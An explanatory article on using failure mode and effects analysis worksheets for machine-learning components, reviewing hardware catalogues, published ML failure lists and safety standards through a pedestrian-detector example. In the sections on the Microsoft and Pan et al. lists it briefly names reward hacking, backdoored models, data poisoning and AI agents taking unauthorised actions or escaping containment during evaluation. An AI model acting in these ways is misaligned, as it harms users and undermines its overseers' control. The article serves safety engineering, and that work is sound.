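# Catalogues of machine-learning failure modes for FMEA worksheets

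## What does an FMEA worksheet need from a catalogue of failure modes?

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a design part by part and write down how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what effects it would have. The US military issued the first FMEA guideline, MIL-P-1629, on 9 November 1949. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call it the most widely used reliability technique in the early stages of product development. The C in FMECA stands for criticality, a ranking of how bad each effect is, but most engineers now use the two names interchangeably.

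Engineers usually work upwards in an FMEA, starting from the smallest parts and tracing each failure through the subsystem to the whole machine, on the assumption that only one thing has failed. (Fault tree analysis works downwards, from an accident to the events that could cause it.) Lundteigen and Rausand call the upward analysis complete because it covers every component, but it may still miss some of the ways a component can fail. An engineer can examine every part of a pump and forget one of the ways a valve sticks. A catalogue, which is a prepared list of failure modes or causes, is meant to prevent such omissions.

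### The worksheet

Engineers record an FMEA in a table called a worksheet. Formats vary, often because the customer prescribes one. Lundteigen and Rausand use twelve columns. The first three list the element, its functions and its operational mode. An aircraft, for example, taxis, climbs and cruises, and the same part may fail differently in each phase. The next three give the failure mode, its cause or mechanism (such as corrosion or fatigue), and how the failure would be detected. Two columns then describe the effects on the subsystem and on the system, and the last four cover failure rate, severity, risk-reducing measures and comments.

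Teams usually also rate three of these, often from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how likely somebody is to catch it in time). Many teams combine the three ratings into a "risk priority number". The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US industry body, has since replaced that number with a scheme called Action Priority, according to its *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* page.

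A catalogue can provide possible failure modes and causes, and a good one also includes how often each mode occurs and how to detect it. No catalogue can fill all twelve columns, because effects and severity depend on the machine that contains the part. For example, the same failure mode, "no output", is a nuisance for a pump in a garden fountain but an emergency for one in a reactor's cooling loop.

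### Mode, cause and effect

A failure mode is the way an item fails to do what it should, as seen at its output. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres per minute. Its failure modes are no output, too little output, too much output, and output that fluctuates too much. Each is a departure from the stated requirement, without which nobody could say whether 98 litres per minute counts as a failure. The failure cause is what brings the mode about, such as a seized bearing. The failure effect is what the mode leads to in the surrounding system, such as an overheating engine.

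Computer scientists have a finer vocabulary for the same sequence. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined three linked terms:

- A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An *error* is the part of the system's total state, whether hidden inside it or visible to its users, that may lead to a failure.
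- A *fault* is the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error.

A fault can lie dormant for years. Suppose a billing program has a fault, a wrong constant in a branch that runs only on 29 February. On that date the program computes a wrong total and holds it in memory. The wrong total in memory is an error. The program fails if that total reaches the invoice, but not if another routine overwrites it before anyone prints it.

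Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault in the system that contains it, where it may produce a new error and a new failure. On a worksheet, a part's failure mode therefore reappears in the cause column for the assembly above. The FMEA handbook that AIAG and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published in 2019 has the same arrangement. As Quality Digest describes it, the failure mode sits at the level under study, its effect one level up and its cause one level down. A short circuit, for example, is a mode in the row for the capacitor and a cause in the row for the power supply. If a catalogue doesn't give the level of its entries, the engineer has to guess which column they belong in.

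### What a hardware catalogue supplies

Engineers can look up the failure modes of electronic and mechanical parts. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) has a table of common parts that gives each mode's share of failures. For a ceramic capacitor, the shares are 0.49 for a short circuit, 0.29 for a change in value and 0.22 for an open circuit. The engineer multiplies each share by the part's failure rate. At an invented rate of ten failures per billion hours, the worksheet entries would be 4.9 for the short circuit, 2.9 for the change in value and 2.2 for the open circuit. The Department of Defense describes the shares as estimates that users should revise from their own experience.

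The table comes from an early edition of a specialised catalogue whose later edition is Quanterion Solutions' *Failure Mode / Mechanism Distribution 2013* (2013). The compilers pooled published reports, repair records from government databases and laboratory analyses of failed parts. They acknowledge that nobody can confirm what a repair technician wrote down at the time, and that a laboratory may stress a part differently from use in the field. The merged percentages are averages over many component types, quality levels and environments.

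Their sample entry for an actuator (a device that moves something on command) shows how few failures a percentage can be based on. The entry draws on six sources. After the compilers set aside failures of unknown cause, induced failures, bad workmanship and a remainder of rare items, "spurious position change" is the most common mode at 43.8 per cent, or 7 out of 16. Even the 7 seems to have been calculated, because the source's entry gives percentages, 70 and 30, which the compilers' rule converts to counts of 7 and 3. The 1998 table also lists an actuator, with spurious position change at 0.36, binding at 0.27, leaking at 0.22 and seizing at 0.15. Binding and leaking made up almost half of that distribution, but neither has a percentage in the 2013 entry.

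The same listing mixes failure modes with failure mechanisms. Quanterion Solutions defines a mode as the observable consequence of failure and a mechanism as the physical process that causes it, yet the listing puts "worn" and "ripped boot" in the same column as "spurious position change". The compilers acknowledge the problem for transformers, where one source may report "shorted" and another "insulation failure". They advise the user to drop "insulation failure" or, if confident that it led to the short, to merge the two entries.

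An engineer should therefore not rely heavily on the percentages. The list is more useful because its entries come from reported events, and each has a source number that lets a reader trace an entry such as "ripped boot" to its origin. It is fair to ask at least this much of a catalogue for any other kind of component.

### Seven ways for a function to fail

Engineers can start from functions when no parts list exists yet. The 2019 handbook has seven general types of function failure. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI components* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) reproduces them with short explanations. The examples below apply the seven types to a windscreen wiper.

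| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No function | The wiper does not move. |
| Partial function | It clears only half of its arc. |
| Degraded function | Its sweep gets slower from one winter to the next. |
| Intermittent function | It stops and restarts at random. |
| Unintended function | It starts on a dry day, with the switch off. |
| Exceeding function | It runs faster than its highest permitted speed. |
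| Delayed function | It starts five seconds after the driver turns the switch. |

The last two types are new in the 2019 edition, and the handbook does not present the seven as the only ones. They work as prompts and apply to nearly anything that has a function, but they include no frequencies because they do not come from counts of how often wipers fail in each way.

Campean and colleagues say that engineers using such a list have to judge each failure mode against the specification of the function, measuring both in the same unit. For the wiper, the units are sweeps per minute and degrees of arc. The list therefore isn't much help until the team has written down the requirement with numbers.

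### Components that learn from data

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data, through machine learning, rather than from rules that someone wrote. The example throughout is a pedestrian detector in a car. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to the detector, a trained model. For each image, the detector outputs boxes around the people it has found, each with a score between 0 and 1. Other software discards low-scoring boxes and passes the rest to the emergency-braking controller.

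To build such a detector, developers first collect images, for example from cars on recording drives. These images are the training data. Annotators then draw a box around every pedestrian. These boxes are the labels, and the labels that developers take as correct are the ground truth. During training, a program runs the model on an image, measures how far the model's boxes are from the labels, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (often many millions of numbers) to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.

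Developers also hold back some labelled images as a test set, which they use to measure how well the finished model does on images not used in training. In the simplest case, they then freeze the parameters and install the model in cars. The images the model receives in operation have no labels, so the car cannot look up whether a box is right. The car maker intends the system for certain roads, weather and light, which make up its operating domain.

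### Why the hardware entries do not carry over

Hardware catalogues have entries for the camera, its cable and the processor, but none for the model that runs on the processor. The hardware entries cannot be used for the model.

One reason is that a trained model does not wear out. Its parameters are stored numbers and, barring a memory fault, they are the same after ten years as on the first day. If the detector does worse in its tenth year, the streets, the clothes or the camera have changed. A percentage such as the capacitor's 0.49 is also meaningful only when many separate parts fail at different times. Copies of a model are identical, so given the same image and the same computation, every car in the fleet misses the same pedestrian. How often that happens depends on how often such a scene occurs on the road. Lundteigen and Rausand use the term *systematic fault* for a fault that comes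 from design or installation, without a preceding hardware failure. Faults in a model's fitted behaviour are systematic in this sense.

Ordinary software also lacks standardised failure probabilities, according to VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide for car makers that includes AI models in its scope. Analysts rely on assumptions and past experience instead, which makes their estimates less reliable.

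The missing specification is the more serious obstacle, because it affects the failure-mode column. The pump had a specified range of 100 to 110 litres. For the detector, developers can write "find every pedestrian", but that does not settle whether to count a child in a pushchair, a cyclist who has dismounted, or a person with only a hand showing behind a van. In practice, labellers decide such cases one at a time, and not always in the same way. VDA warns that an FMEA leaves out risks from states that nobody has detected, specified or modelled. Avižienis and colleagues also note that a service can fail because its specification did not adequately describe the function. A detector can therefore match every label in the test set and still not do what the car needs.

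A team can write a partial specification, as car makers do when they set ranges, response times and miss rates. The seven function types then become usable again, and Campean and colleagues have adapted them to AI functions. But the types don't include the information that hardware handbooks take from repair records about which failure modes have occurred in similar components and what caused them.

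### One row for the pedestrian detector

The row below fills in the twelve columns for one failure of the detector. Its requirement is invented and simpler than a real one.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element | Pedestrian detector (trained model, front camera) |
| Function | Output a box around every pedestrian 5 to 50 metres ahead, within 100 milliseconds |
| Operational mode | Driving in town at night |
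| Failure mode | No box for a pedestrian who is in view |
| Failure cause | Few night images of people in dark clothing in the training data |
| Detection of failure | Before release: separate test results for night images. On the road: comparison with radar |
| Effect on the subsystem | The braking controller receives no pedestrian |
| Effect on the system | The car does not brake and hits the pedestrian |
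| Failure rate | No published figure; the team must estimate it from night drives |
| Severity | 10 (death or major injury) |
| Risk-reducing measures | Record and label more night images; let radar trigger the brakes on its own |
| Comments | The function does not settle whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian |

This row follows the same chain from fault to failure as the billing program. The shortage of night images has left the parameters poorly fitted to dark figures on dark streets, a fault that stays dormant during the day. When someone in a black coat steps off the kerb after sunset, the model gives that region too low a score, which is the error. The software then discards the box, which is the detector's failure. Whether the car also fails depends on the rest of the system. For example, the controller may still brake in time if the next image, a fraction of a second later,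 yields a good score.

In the worksheet for the emergency brake as a whole, "no box" moves to the cause column and the failure mode is "no braking". The team can also go down a level and analyse its own data collection as a process. "Few night images" then becomes the failure mode, and the cause may be that the recording cars went out only in office hours. Two catalogues can therefore list the same shortage of night images, one as a failure mode and the other as a cause, without contradicting each other.

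## Which general catalogues exist for machine learning, and how are they organised?

Since 2019, researchers and companies have published several lists of the ways a learned component can fail. Five of them try to cover the whole component, and these range in length from three entries to 37. Their compilers grouped failures by whether someone caused them on purpose, by where the weakness comes from, by the development step that went wrong, or by the level of the system at which the failure appears. Most of the entries come from research papers and the compilers' own experience, whereas hardware catalogues draw on repair records.

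### One failure mode with three causes

The coarsest list is for hospitals that want to use a model safely. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) worked through an FMEA for a medical scan that a model processes, for example by marking possible tumours, before physicians interpret it. Their worksheet lists a single failure mode for the model, "faulty model prediction", with three causes. They rated each cause from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and detection, and multiplied the ratings to get the risk priority number.

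| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

On the scale used by Mercolli and colleagues, a detection rating of 10 means that the failure has more than a 20 per cent chance of going unnoticed. They give the non-robust model that rating because they assume that the hospital knows nothing about the model's robustness, its ability to cope with small variations in the input. The score of 240 therefore reflects the hospital's lack of knowledge as much as the danger of the failure. They warn against using the numbers as a reference for a real FMEA, because their example is generic and because even in a real case such ratings are often subjective and can vary widely.

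In the next part of the worksheet, "faulty ML output" is a cause, and the failure mode is "faulty data interpretation" by the physicians. The analysis has moved up a level, as it did when "no box" became a cause of "no braking". This suggests that a hospital that cannot retrain a model can still lower the model's detection rating in a second round of the analysis if physicians reliably check the output.

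Three causes may be enough for a buyer but are too few for the developers of the pedestrian detector. "Non-robust model" could mean too few night images, careless labels or a badly chosen training procedure, and each needs a different remedy.

### Failures with and without an attacker

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), at Microsoft and Harvard University, compiled a longer list of 17 failure modes in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. They divided the list by whether an attacker intends the failure.

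Eleven entries are intentional failures, in which an attacker tries to get a wrong result, extract private training data or steal the model. They include the "perturbation attack" (making small changes to an input), the "poisoning attack" (contaminating the training data), "model stealing" (rebuilding a model from its answers) and "backdoor ML" (a supplier training the model to misbehave when the input contains a secret trigger). For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues describe what the attacker compromises, how much they need to know about the model, and whether they break any access rules. In seven of the eleven, the attacker breaks no access rules and uses the system much as an ordinary customer would.

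The other six entries are unintentional.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A game-playing program collects points in a way its designers did not intend. |
| Side effects | A robot that has to move a box knocks over a vase on the way. |
| Distributional shifts | A program learns to avoid lava in a simulation, but fails when researchers move the lava slightly. |
| Natural adversarial examples | A model gets an image wrong although nobody has tampered with it. |
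| Common corruption | Fog, noise or a change in brightness makes image recognition much less accurate. |
| Incomplete testing | Developers prepare for an attacker who alters a stop sign, but not for wind that knocks the sign down. |

Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The definition fits the robot, which did what its designer rewarded it for, but not the image model in fog, because that model's answer is incorrect.

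Reward hacking and side effects occur in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The pedestrian detector learns from labelled images instead, so only four of the six entries apply to it. None of the four is a failure mode in the worksheet's sense. Fog, for example, is a cause of a missing box. Incomplete testing prevents the developers from finding out that the detector misses people, so it belongs with the detection of failures rather than their causes. The list also has no entry for careless labelling, since it covers bad training data only under poisoning, where an attacker is responsible.

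In their summary table, Siva Kumar and colleagues wrongly attribute natural adversarial examples to "hard negative mining", which is a method of finding inputs that a model already gets wrong. Their more detailed table is correct. The summary entry needs correcting before anyone copies it into the cause column of a worksheet.

The list is for software developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers. Siva Kumar and colleagues revised it after working with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They report that Microsoft changed its development process as a result, and that its machine-learning engineers now look for threats before release. Two companion documents help with this: a guide to identifying threats, and a "bug bar" that rates each weakness, for example as "critical" or "important". They leave out technical defences because these depend on the situation.

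Nearly every entry has an example from the research literature. Most of the examples are experiments, which show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in service. One exception is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from users' messages and was corrupted by some users. The compilers call the list a "living document" that may be incomplete.

### Sources of weakness in a perception model

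Engineers at Bosch, a car-parts supplier, compiled a list for a narrower purpose. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes nine "safety concerns" about deep neural networks, the many-layered models that usually handle perception in automated cars. Perception means recognising roads, signs and people from sensor data. The table applies the nine concerns to the pedestrian detector.

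| Safety concern | Example |
|---|---|
| The data are a poor approximation of the real world | The camera sits at a different angle in the cars on sale than in the recording cars. |
| Distribution shift over time | New vehicles look different from those in the training images. |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Nobody can work out why the detector missed someone. |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | A dangerous scene is so rare that test drivers never meet it. |
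| Unreliable confidence information | The detector gives a lamp post a score of 0.98. |
| Brittleness | A little noise in the image makes a box disappear. |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Almost identical frames from one video are in both sets. |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Annotators overlook some of the pedestrians. |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | A missed pedestrian 500 metres away counts as much as one directly in front of the car. |

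Willers and colleagues' definition of a concern covers both direct causes of a weakness and properties that make the model's safety hard to assess. Poor labels fit both descriptions, because they harm the model during training and distort the test results. Incomprehensible behaviour only makes it harder to find out why the detector missed somebody, so an engineer who enters it as a cause has not identified what went wrong.

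A later Bosch paper expanded the nine concerns to fourteen after discussions with safety experts. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, sorted them into four categories:

- *Open-world context* includes the problem that developers can describe the operating domain only roughly, and that their data cover only part of it.
- *Data and dataset preparation* covers weaknesses that come from the data themselves.
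- *Characteristics of the network* covers properties of the trained model.
- *Analysis and evaluation* covers how developers assess the model within its operating domain.

The categories are meant to help a company assign each concern to the right team. The data and network categories are specific to deep learning, while the other two apply to any component of an automated car. The new scheme also separates two sources of distribution shift. One is change in the world. For example, when electric scooters appeared, detectors trained on older images were likely to classify scooter riders as pedestrians. The other is the dataset and the domain it comes from.

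Abrecht and colleagues use the vocabulary of ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, to explain how the concerns can lead to accidents. The standard covers functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. In one of their examples, a network's training data contains no signs of a certain new type. This gap is the safety concern, and it leaves the network with a functional insufficiency. When the car meets such a sign (the "triggering condition"), the network fails to recognise it (an "output insufficiency"), and the car may drive on when it should stop (hazardous behaviour). If the network misclassifies the sign as another that also requires a stop, the car stops and no harm follows.

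This chain fits the worksheet well, with the safety concern in the cause column, the output insufficiency in the failure-mode column and the hazardous behaviour in the effects column. None of the twelve columns is for the triggering condition, so the engineer has to put it under the operational mode or add it to the cause. For the pedestrian detector, the shortage of night images is the safety concern and a person in a black coat after sunset is the triggering condition. A team should record both, because the failure rate also depends on how many people in dark clothes are out at night.

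Abrecht and colleagues give two reasons for cataloguing concerns. First, a list of wrong outputs would not be enough, because the same wrong output can have very different triggers, each of which needs its own remedy. Second, concerns carry over from one project to the next, whereas a remedy usually has to be designed and evaluated for a particular system. Willers and colleagues had included remedies, such as a planned strategy for collecting data.

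Abrecht and colleagues consider only models that produce detailed output for an image, such as boxes, and exclude those that give one label to the whole image. They also assume that people use the car as intended and that its design does not change in any major way. The pedestrian detector falls within these limits, but a model that sorts X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal" does not. The entries are based on published research and expert judgement, and neither paper gives counts of how often each concern has led to a failure.

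### Failures at each step of development

A team can also go through the work that produces a model and ask what could go wrong at each stage. Factories do this for manufacturing with a process FMEA, whose rows are steps such as drilling or painting instead of parts. In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) applied this method to machine learning. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and one works for TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They reason that a good process should lead to a good model.

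Schmitt and colleagues divide development into eleven steps and describe 37 potential failures, each with at least one possible mitigation.

| Step | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | 3 | The team requests too little data. |
| 2. Collect data | 3 | The data do not match the request. |
| 3. Ingest data | 3 | A delay in importing the data leaves the model with outdated information. |
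| 4. Validate data | 3 | Nobody notices anomalies that bias the model. |
| 5. Preprocess data | 3 | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data. |
| 6. Train model | 3 | The model overfits: it fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. |
| 7. Tune model | 3 | Irrelevant features make the model more complex and less accurate. |
| 8. Analyse model | 3 | The team relies on a single measure of performance. |
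| 9. Deploy model | 6 | The team cannot go back to an earlier release. |
| 10. Validate model | 4 | The test set is not independent. |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | 3 | Without feedback from the field, nobody notices that performance has drifted. |

The list has fewer than 37 distinct problems because some appear under more than one step. Incomplete data and outdated data are each listed under requesting, collecting and importing data, and overfitting is listed under both training and validation. Such repetition is normal in a process FMEA, since a different team may be responsible for each step, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how much the list covers.

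Some of the mitigations also don't address the failures they are listed for. For delays in importing data, the paper recommends early checks of data quality, which would not speed up the import. For the choice of a wrong algorithm, it recommends automatic tuning of the model's settings, which would leave the wrong algorithm in place. In their conference slides, Schmitt and colleagues recommend training several kinds of model and comparing them, which is a better answer to the second problem. A team should therefore check that a mitigation addresses the failure before copying it.

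#### How failures become causes in the template

Schmitt and colleagues also turned the list into a worksheet template, which anyone can download from GitHub. Four columns are already filled in: the development step, the failure mode, its causes, and the best practice that could prevent it. The team using the template adds the effects, ratings and recommended actions.

Another column contains guide words, which are prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" or "too little" that an analyst applies to a step to think of ways it could go wrong. The three rows for the step "Preprocess Data" show how they work.

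| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values | Standardise data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Incorrect normalisation or scaling | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering | Document transformations |

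(Normalisation and scaling put numbers on a common range. Feature engineering means deriving more useful quantities from raw data, such as a speed from two positions.)

Schmitt and colleagues call the three items in the cause column "potential failures" in the body of the paper, but the template lists them as causes of a single failure mode. The full wording also includes an effect, since they write that poor handling of missing values "can introduce biases". A team working from the body of the paper would therefore record three failure modes for this step, while a team working from the template would record one. Neither is wrong, but the two teams could not compare their counts.

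The column headings add to the problem. The failure-mode column is headed "Potential Failure Mode of the ML Model of Interest", but insufficient preprocessing is a failure of a development step. The model's own failure mode would be a missing or misplaced box in its output. Schmitt and colleagues also match their cause column to the "effects" column of an ordinary process FMEA, probably by mistake, since the template has another column for effects. The simplest solution is to read the template as an analysis of the development process and keep a separate worksheet for the model, where "insufficient data preprocessing" becomes a cause.

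While compiling the list, Schmitt and colleagues noticed that the failure modes fell into three groups: data issues (such as biased, insufficient or outdated data), model limitations (such as overfitting) and deployment limitations (such as problems with integration or scaling up). They plan to study whether the groups could serve as guide words, but some of their entries are hard to place. Relying on a single performance measure is an evaluation mistake that doesn't change the data, model or deployment. A security breach during data import may expose private data without making the model worse.

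#### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper has no results from a real project, and Schmitt and colleagues named a practical demonstration as future work. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a webinar in June 2025, Paul Schmitt said that the team had listed the failure modes and causes "that we could come up with". Asked about failures that nobody has thought of, another presenter replied that the method was not guaranteed to find them all. The presenters said that Torc had been trying the method on a model for several months, and they invited other organisations to share what they learned from using it.

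None of the eleven steps in the 2025 list covered labelling tasks such as drawing boxes or assigning classes, though labels came up under "Preprocess Data" in a medical example about cleaning them. One of the webinar's presenters explained why labelling errors matter to an analyst. If annotators repeatedly made the same mistake, a team may respond to the resulting failure by asking for more training data, even though the data were adequate and more images with the same mistake would not help.

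In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) added a new "Step 5" for constructing ground truth or, for reinforcement learning, reward signals. They also added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before requesting any data. Step 5 was "Preprocess Data" in the 2025 version, so teams comparing old and new worksheets should match steps by name rather than number.

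The 2026 paper also has new criteria for rating severity, occurrence and detection, because the usual criteria had proved ambiguous for development work. For example, a factory can rate occurrence by counting how many of a thousand holes it drilled in the wrong place, but a team may choose its algorithm only once in a project.

Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues describe the method as "proven" and illustrate the new steps with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. Such examples can show that a team can use the worksheet, but showing that the list contains the right failures would require comparing its entries with the failures that later occurred.

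### Failures at four levels of a system

The most recent of the five lists is the broadest. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapted the methods of reliability engineering to AI, including systems far more complicated than the pedestrian detector. Many of these are AI agents, which are programs that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Pan, Hong and Xie distinguish four levels at which such a system can fail:

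1. A technical component fails, as when a model makes a wrong prediction.
2. The operating loop fails, as when an agent chooses the wrong tool or goes on retrying without limit.
3. The agent's conduct is unacceptable, as when it does something that nobody authorised.
4. The network of agents or its governance fails, as when errors spread from one agent to the next.

Their "AI-FMEA" table has twelve failure modes, and some of them span several levels. Four rows are shown here in shortened form.

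| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Detection signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution or concept drift | 1 | New users or sensors | Errors on a fixed set of check cases | Monitoring and re-evaluation |
| Brittleness to perturbation | 1–2 | Reliance on superficial cues | A large change in output after rewording | Checks on format; a safe fallback mode |
| Unsafe actions | 2–3 | Unclear procedures; too many permissions | Attempts to run destructive commands | Fewer permissions; human confirmation |
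| Multi-agent information loss | 4 | Repeated summarising | Important facts missing after a handover | Fewer handovers; source excerpts |

The other eight are miscalibration (confidence that does not match accuracy), unsupported generation, unsound reasoning, tool failure, corrupted memory, harmful group behaviour among agents, traps set by an adversary, and failure to contain a system during its evaluation.

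The detection-signals column is useful because it lists what to look for once the system is running, but most of the table is irrelevant to the pedestrian detector. Drift, brittleness and miscalibration apply directly, and tool failure may apply if the term covers a computer that responds too late. The text gives label noise and missing data as examples of poor training data, but neither has its own row. The table lists drift as a failure mode, although on the detector's worksheet it would be a cause of missing boxes.

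The entry for unsound reasoning also departs from the usual definition of a failure mode. Pan and colleagues treat sound reasoning as part of what the system has to do, so they count it as a failure when a language model reaches the right answer from an invented premise. An engineer who looked only at the final answer would miss this failure. To use this entry, a team has to write a requirement for the reasoning as well as for the answer. It also has to check the reasoning, which is difficult because the explanation a model prints may not be how it reached its answer.

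Pan and colleagues take their material from published research and from reported incidents, such as an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. They use the incidents to identify causes and do not calculate failure rates from them. A report of one wrong answer doesn't show how many right answers the chatbot gave.

They do calculate rates where the extent of use is known. They analysed 479 occasions when test cars from four companies in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had also reported their mileage, and ranking them by events per mile gave a different order from ranking by number of events. These rates are for whole vehicles, but a worksheet needs a rate for each failure mode.

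## Which causes of failure do safety standards and assurance guidance list?

The five lists above are optional, but a customer, certifier or regulator may require engineers to follow a safety standard. Most standards and guides that cover machine learning contain no catalogue. They explain how a cause leads to a failure, or where to look, and engineers then write their own list for each project.

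Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover road vehicles: ISO 21448:2022, whose Annex D.2 is about machine learning, and *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers industry in general, and ISO wrote it with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and AMLAS is a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. BS/AAMI 34971 covers medical devices, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance for aircraft.

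| Document | What it offers | Is it binding? | Can anyone read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, Annex D.2 | Advice on analysing the training process | No, the annex is informative | For sale |
| TR 5469 | Risk factors | No, it is a technical report | For sale; the free sample stops in clause 6 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A causal model with classes of root cause | Partly: it has requirements on how to analyse | For sale; the free preview has the introduction and the headings |
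| UL 4600 | Prompts for a safety argument | Partly: some prompts are compulsory | Free to view online |
| AMLAS | A process and patterns of argument | No | Free |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Examples of hazards | No, it is a guide | For sale |
| EASA guidance | Objectives for the developer | No, it is a concept paper | Free |

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, so "binding" here means only that a company must comply if it claims to conform to the standard. Such a company must meet every requirement worded with "shall". Informative annexes contain only explanations and examples.

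### Functional insufficiency

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers functional insufficiencies of specification or performance. It replaced a 2019 version and extended the scope to all levels of driving automation. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on failure analysis for automated driving, ISO 26262 does not sufficiently cover the insufficiencies of AI components, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

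The pedestrian detector has an insufficiency of specification because its requirement does not define whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. It also has an insufficiency of performance if it misses too many people in dark clothing. The two need different remedies. More training images will not fix the first, because the team still has to decide whether to label people pushing bicycles as pedestrians.

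The distinction also affects which components engineers analyse. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give an example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). A car lets the driver take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. When the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature.

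Abbaspour and colleagues used ISO 26262 to rate this event 2 out of 3 for severity, 2 out of 4 for exposure and 2 out of 3 for controllability (how hard it is for the driver to avert harm). These ratings put the event in the lowest category, "quality management", which carries no special safety requirements. ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for any event with severity and controllability ratings above zero. A team that used only ISO 26262 might never list the causes of the perception error.

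Sources also disagree on what "fault" and "error" mean. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a fault produces an error, which may produce a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reverses the first two terms. It follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. ISO/PAS 8800 appears to put faults first, as Avižienis and colleagues do, because the definition of AI safety reproduced in slides by the software company Jama Software (2025) refers to "AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies". A team that combines entries from several standards should write down which definitions it uses.

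### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the clearest open account of how these terms fit together. Burton adapts the fault–error–failure chain to trained models. He leaves out faults in the computer that runs the model because existing standards already cover them.

His model separates the trained model from the "ML system" around it, which includes post-processing, the software that checks or corrects the model's outputs. For the pedestrian detector, the chain has six steps:

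1. *Root cause.* The training data contain few night images of people in dark clothing.
2. *Insufficiency.* The model has not learned to tell dark figures from dark backgrounds.
3. *Triggering condition.* A person in a black coat steps off an unlit kerb.
4. *Erroneous model output.* The model gives the person's box a score of 0.2.
5. *Insufficient compensation.* The post-processing software discards the box, and a comparison with radar does not restore it.
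6. *Hazardous output.* The ML system reports an empty road to the braking controller.

Engineers can break the chain by collecting more night images (step 1), keeping the car off unlit roads (step 3) or improving the comparison with radar (step 5). Burton calls remedies like the first design-time measures. The comparison with radar and a limit on the car's speed in bad weather are operation-time measures.

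He also describes exacerbating factors, which make the remedies less effective but don't start the chain. Examples are model results that nobody can explain and certain training data being hard to obtain. "Incomprehensible behaviour" from the Bosch list fits this category and belongs with the comments or the detection of failures on a worksheet.

#### What counts as a failure

A failure is a departure from a requirement, so Burton needed a way of writing requirements for a model whose correct outputs nobody can list in full. He used a "safety contract". The developers state assumptions A about the input and guarantees G about the output. With M(i) as the system's output for an input i, the contract is:

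for every input i: if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) must be true.

For the detector, A might be "the pedestrian is 5 to 50 metres ahead and at least half visible". G might be "the system reports the pedestrian in at least one of any three consecutive images". Burton's guarantees can also cover robustness to small input changes and the reliability of the scores. For example, about 80 per cent of all boxes with a score of 0.8 should contain a pedestrian.

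Nobody can check every possible input. The developers instead measure a failure rate, λ, on a sample:

λ = (inputs for which A is true and G is false) ÷ (inputs for which A is true).

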